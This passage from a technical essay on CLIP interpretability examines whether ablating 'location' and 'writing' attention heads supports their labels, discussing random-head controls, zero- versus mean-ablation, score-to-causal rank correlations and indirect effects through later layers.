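A constant shift can still raise worst-group accuracy. In the unaltered ViT-L/14, a shift towards "landbird" would raise accuracy on landbirds on water (47.7%) and lower it on waterbirds on land (66.2%), and worst-group accuracy would rise until the two were equal. If the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the average landbird on water lies 0.06 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the average waterbird on land lies 0.42 on the right side. A shift cannot change the sum of these two positions, 0.36,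 so worst-group accuracy peaks at about 57%, when both averages are 0.18 on the right side. The best random draw reached 57.7%, so it may have done little more than shift the balance between the classes.

Removing the location heads did much more than that. The next table gives the same estimate for all three models, using the most favourable constant shift for each.

| Model | Estimated worst-group accuracy, all heads intact | Estimated worst-group accuracy, location heads removed |
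|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55% | 70% |
| ViT-L/14 | 57% | 75% |
| ViT-H/14 | 55% | 69% |

By this estimate, the removal helped all three models by similar amounts. The measured gain for ViT-H/14 was only six points, probably because this model is strongly biased towards "landbird". The estimate depends on the assumed distributions, but anyone with the margins could check it by choosing the best shift directly. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report group results for the random draws, which would show whether those draws also reduced the influence of the background.

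Much of the background's influence remains after the heads are removed. Before the removal, ViT-L/14 was 47 points less accurate on landbirds pictured on water than on those pictured on land. Afterwards, it was 22 points less accurate. Other parts of the model must therefore also carry information about the background.

### The rerun with zero-ablation

Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment on ViT-L/14 and compared whole heads with the singular vectors that SITH finds in the heads' weights. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each vector's concept list was related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set the singular value of every vector rated 3 or higher to zero. For the comparison with TextSpan, they zero-ablated the heads instead of mean-ablating them.

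| Removed from ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan's location heads | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors found with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Gentile and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that removing selected parts of a head works better than removing the whole head. But the difference is only 2.6 points, and mean-ablating whole heads reached 72.9% in the original experiment, higher than either result. Zero-ablation also removes each head's average output, so the difference may reflect the type of ablation more than the choice between heads and vectors.

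The two random controls point in opposite directions. In ViT-L/14, random removal raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points in the original experiment and lowered it by almost 3 in the rerun. Several differences in design could explain this:

- The original control reports the best of five draws and the rerun reports an average. If results are normally distributed, the best of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would show a gain of almost 12 points even if a typical draw had no effect.
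- The original control removes whole heads, while the rerun removes singular values scattered across many heads. Scattered effects tend to cancel out, but the vectors of one head may push the margin in the same direction. If the effects of a head's 64 vectors had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, removing the head would have 7.3 times the variance of removing 64 unrelated vectors.
- Gandelsman and colleagues describe mean-ablation, whereas setting singular values to zero amounts to zero-ablation. (One of their appendix tables also mentions zeroing, so their procedure is not entirely clear.)

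The average in the rerun shows that removing random singular values does not usually help. The rerun matches the number of vectors that SITH removed, so its average is not a control for TextSpan's heads. The best of five shows what a lucky choice of whole heads can achieve. Reporting every draw of each kind would have shown both the typical and the best result for singular values and for whole heads.

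### Gains from removing heads without labels

Removing a head can improve CLIP even if nobody knows what the head does. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads without using descriptions of them. They suppressed a head by multiplying its attention to the image patches by 0.1 and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Most of the attention then went to the class token.

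The first experiment used a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads. It suppressed one head at a time and measured how well the model found the image for a given caption. Average recall was 79.9% for the unaltered model and 81.1% without the most harmful head. Suppressing every head whose individual removal had helped raised recall to 82.5%. On separate test images, suppressing the same heads raised recall from 81.1% to 82.6%, so the gain was not limited to the images used to choose them.

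Lin and colleagues then used automated searches to find good combinations, which typically suppressed 30% to 40% of the heads. After they included 500 ImageNet training images in the search data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose in all three OpenCLIP models they tested. The table shows results from the better of their two search methods.

| Model | Unaltered | Selected heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
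| ViT-B | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| ViT-L | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H | 76.2% | 77.3% |

Better accuracy after removing a "location" head is therefore not enough to support the label. But the search does not show that removing arbitrary heads helps, because it chose heads whose removal improved the score. Its gains on ImageNet are far smaller than the 25-point gain on Waterbirds, though the two are hard to compare directly because worst-group accuracy is much more sensitive to changes in the balance between classes.

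Small gains are weaker evidence for a label. Gentile and colleagues strengthened singular vectors whose concepts resembled a dataset's class names and weakened the others. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets, while random scaling lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This difference suggests the concept lists contain some useful information, but Lin and colleagues achieved similar gains without concepts.

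Whether a head is harmful also depends on the task. Suppressing the same heads improved retrieval from 74.8% to 77.4% on photographs of natural scenes, but reduced it from 17.1% to 14.6% on images that included code, formulas and other text. Lin and colleagues had chosen the heads using everyday photographs.

### How to match the control

Randomly chosen control heads should match the labelled heads in number, layer and size of effect. Layer matters because the last few layers produce most of the direct effects. A head with large outputs can also change many predictions even if its label is irrelevant to them, so the control heads need effects of similar size. On Waterbirds, one could compute how much each head's contribution to the margin varies between images, then draw random sets of heads whose total variation is similar to that of the labelled heads.

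Even sets with the same number of heads can have very different effects. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images in which a written word misleads CLIP, such as a cat with the word "Goose" beside it. They suppressed heads that seemed to respond to writing. For each of five models, they also suppressed 20 random sets of the same number of heads from the late layers.

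The effects of removing the random sets had a standard deviation of 7 to 17 points, depending on the model. On average, removing them lowered accuracy in three of the five models, but removing the best of the 20 raised it by 12 to 17 points. Removing the selected heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, more than any random set did in all five models, although the margin in the largest model was only 0.2 points. On ordinary images, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, while removing the random sets lowered it by 4 to 12 points on average.

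With this much variation, five random draws are too few to support a conclusion from one model. If the location heads on Waterbirds were another random set, they would beat all five others one time in six. They did so in three models, which would happen once in 216 times if the results were independent and the controls well matched. Together, the three results are fairly strong evidence that the labels pick out unusual heads.

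Suppressing selected heads can seem to work better than suppressing random ones until the random heads are matched to them by layer. Liu and colleagues also tested the image encoder of a larger vision–language model, using one random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. Suppressing the random heads worked about as well as suppressing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions, and there was a clear difference only on the hard questions.

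*Head Pursuit*, a study of text-generating models by Basile and colleagues, used a better design. Besides matching the random heads by layer, it drew ten random sets for each set of selected heads and excluded the selected heads from them. It also checked whether an intervention affected the targeted ability more than other abilities.

Basile and colleagues tested heads for country names in Mistral-7B, a language model, by reversing the sign of the heads' outputs and giving the model trivia questions. Once they had reversed eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, performance fell noticeably more on questions whose answer was a country than on other questions. Reversing random heads had no significant effect on either kind of question.

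They also selected heads with the Logit Lens, a simpler method that scores how strongly a head's output favours country names. Reversing these heads lowered performance on country questions more than reversing random heads did, so a comparison with random heads alone would have suggested that they were country heads. But performance on the other questions fell about equally, which showed that these heads were important in general.

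A label should also predict what happens when a head becomes stronger. When Basile and colleagues multiplied the outputs of 32 selected heads by five, an image-captioning model used over 60% more words from the targeted group, whether colours, sentiments or quantities. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this increase. The equivalent test on Waterbirds would amplify the location heads and check whether CLIP relies more on the background.

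### Comparing scores with measured effects

One can also remove each head separately and rank all the heads by the effect, rather than compare one selected set with random ones. Liu and colleagues did this for images with misleading words, suppressing each late head on its own and measuring how much more often CLIP recognised the object. They then compared this causal ranking with rankings from scores that do not require removing any heads.

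Two of the scores use a sparse dictionary trained on each head's outputs. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a dictionary entry most strongly. An entry for writing should have low clarity, because its images show different things and have only writing in common. The text attribution score estimates how much of an entry's activation comes from image patches with writing on them. A third score uses gradients to estimate the influence of these patches without a dictionary.

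The table gives each score's rank correlation with the causal ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Text attribution | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Gradients without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

All three scores contain real information about which heads matter, but in the larger model even the best leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

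The clarity score can also fail badly. Liu and colleagues recomputed it on 2,500 images after adding different kinds of writing to them, while the causal ranking stayed the same. They measured the similarity between images in CLIP's space and in that of DINOv2, the vision model trained without captions.

| Writing on the images | ViT-B/16, CLIP space | ViT-B/16, DINOv2 space | ViT-H/14, CLIP space | ViT-H/14, DINOv2 space |
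|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One word on all images | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With five different words, the clarity score in CLIP's space lost most of its relation to the causal ranking in ViT-B/16 and all of it in ViT-H/14. CLIP places images with the same written word close together, whatever else they show, so an entry that responds to writing scores high because it seems to have one clear subject. DINOv2 does not group images this way, and the same sets of images remained informative when Liu and colleagues compared them in its space.

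TextSpan and SITH also choose their texts in CLIP's space, so similar distortions could affect their labels. Liu and colleagues did not test text labels, but some of their examples come from ViT-L/14, which allows a small comparison. If both papers number the heads in the same order, one of the heads that Liu and colleagues selected for writing is head 13 of layer 23. TextSpan's five texts for this head include "Photo taken in a museum" and "Collage of vintage magazine clippings", and none mentions letters or words. Museums and magazines often contain writing, so the texts may describe where the writing appears without naming it. The papers agree better on head 6 of layer 22, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "Animals" and Liu and colleagues include among the heads they present as responding to objects.

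On Waterbirds, a ranking of this kind would be easy to compute for direct effects. One would place the same birds in front of both backgrounds and calculate, for each head $h$,

$$B_h = \operatorname{avg}_{\text{water}}\langle c_h,\; t_{\text{waterbird}} - t_{\text{landbird}}\rangle - \operatorname{avg}_{\text{land}}\langle c_h,\; t_{\text{waterbird}} - t_{\text{landbird}}\rangle ,$$

where $c_h$ is the head contribution. The margin is a sum over components, so $B_h$ is the head's share of the background's total effect on it. Location heads should have the highest values. This would test all the location labels at once, including whether the researchers missed any heads.

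### Influence through later layers

Mean-ablating a head's direct contribution leaves its influence on later layers in place. Suppose a head in layer 20 detects water and adds 1 to the margin, and a head in layer 22 uses this information to add another 2. The background then has a total effect of 3.

| Intervention | Remaining effect of the background |
|---|---|
| Remove the direct term of the layer 20 head | 2 |
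| Remove the direct term of the layer 22 head | 1 |
| Remove the layer 20 head while the model runs | 0 |

The head in layer 22 looks more important when judged by direct effects, although it only passes on what the earlier head detected. Similar relaying may explain some of the background's remaining influence in the Waterbirds experiment. For example, a location head in layer 20 could still have supplied information to unlabelled heads in later layers after its direct term was removed.

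The other experiments changed the model while it was running or edited its weights, so their results include effects on later layers. This makes the results more complete but harder to interpret, because the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Reversing a head's sign replaces its information with the opposite, which can do more harm than removing it. Redirecting attention to the class token replaces the head's usual output with a different one. Lin and colleagues found that retrieval improved as they reduced attention to image patches to a tenth, but got worse again when they reduced it further. A head's measured importance can therefore depend on how one removes it.

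Running each ablation twice would separate a head's direct influence on the final sum from its influence through later layers. One run would change only the head's term in the sum, and the other would change its output during the computation. The difference between the results would be the head's influence through later layers, including any compensation by other parts of the model.

Redundancy causes a similar problem when a removal has no effect. In an image-describing model, reversing the 16 heads that Basile and colleagues selected for textures barely lowered accuracy on a texture dataset, while reversing 32 lowered it substantially. Other heads probably carried enough of the same information to make up for the loss of the first 16, so the small effect doesn't show that those heads were labelled wrongly.

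### Other properties in the same head

A removal that works as predicted shows that the head carries the property in its label, but the head may carry other properties too. It can write in about 64 directions, and the Waterbirds test measures only one, the difference between the two class texts. A head that encoded places, weather and lighting would pass the test as easily as one that encoded only places.

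The label could also name the wrong property. Water backgrounds are often blue, so a colour head could help CLIP distinguish them from land. Removing the "Colors" heads would be a useful control. If this improved worst-group accuracy as much as removing the location heads did, the experiment could not distinguish between the two labels.

Liu and colleagues found a case where the label "writing" was too narrow. When they recomputed the text attribution score with scrambled characters instead of words, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and changed somewhat more in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads therefore respond mainly to the look of writing, whether or not the characters form readable words. They then replaced the writing with a plain or blank border. In ViT-B/16, the score still predicted the causal ranking almost as well (0.55 compared with 0.57), so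 some of the supposed writing heads apparently respond to borders in general. In ViT-H/14, the correlation fell from 0.35 to at most 0.18, which fits the label better.

The location heads have not had a comparable test. After their removal, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell by 5.6 points in ViT-B/16 and by 7.5 points in ViT-H/14. The models may have lost a helpful background cue, as the label predicts, or the heads may also have carried information about the birds. Testing the same birds on a plain grey background would help decide between these explanations, because it would remove the background cue. Another test would measure how accurately the model classifies types of place and species of bird before and after the removal. If the heads mainly encode location, accuracy should fall sharply for places and barely change for species.
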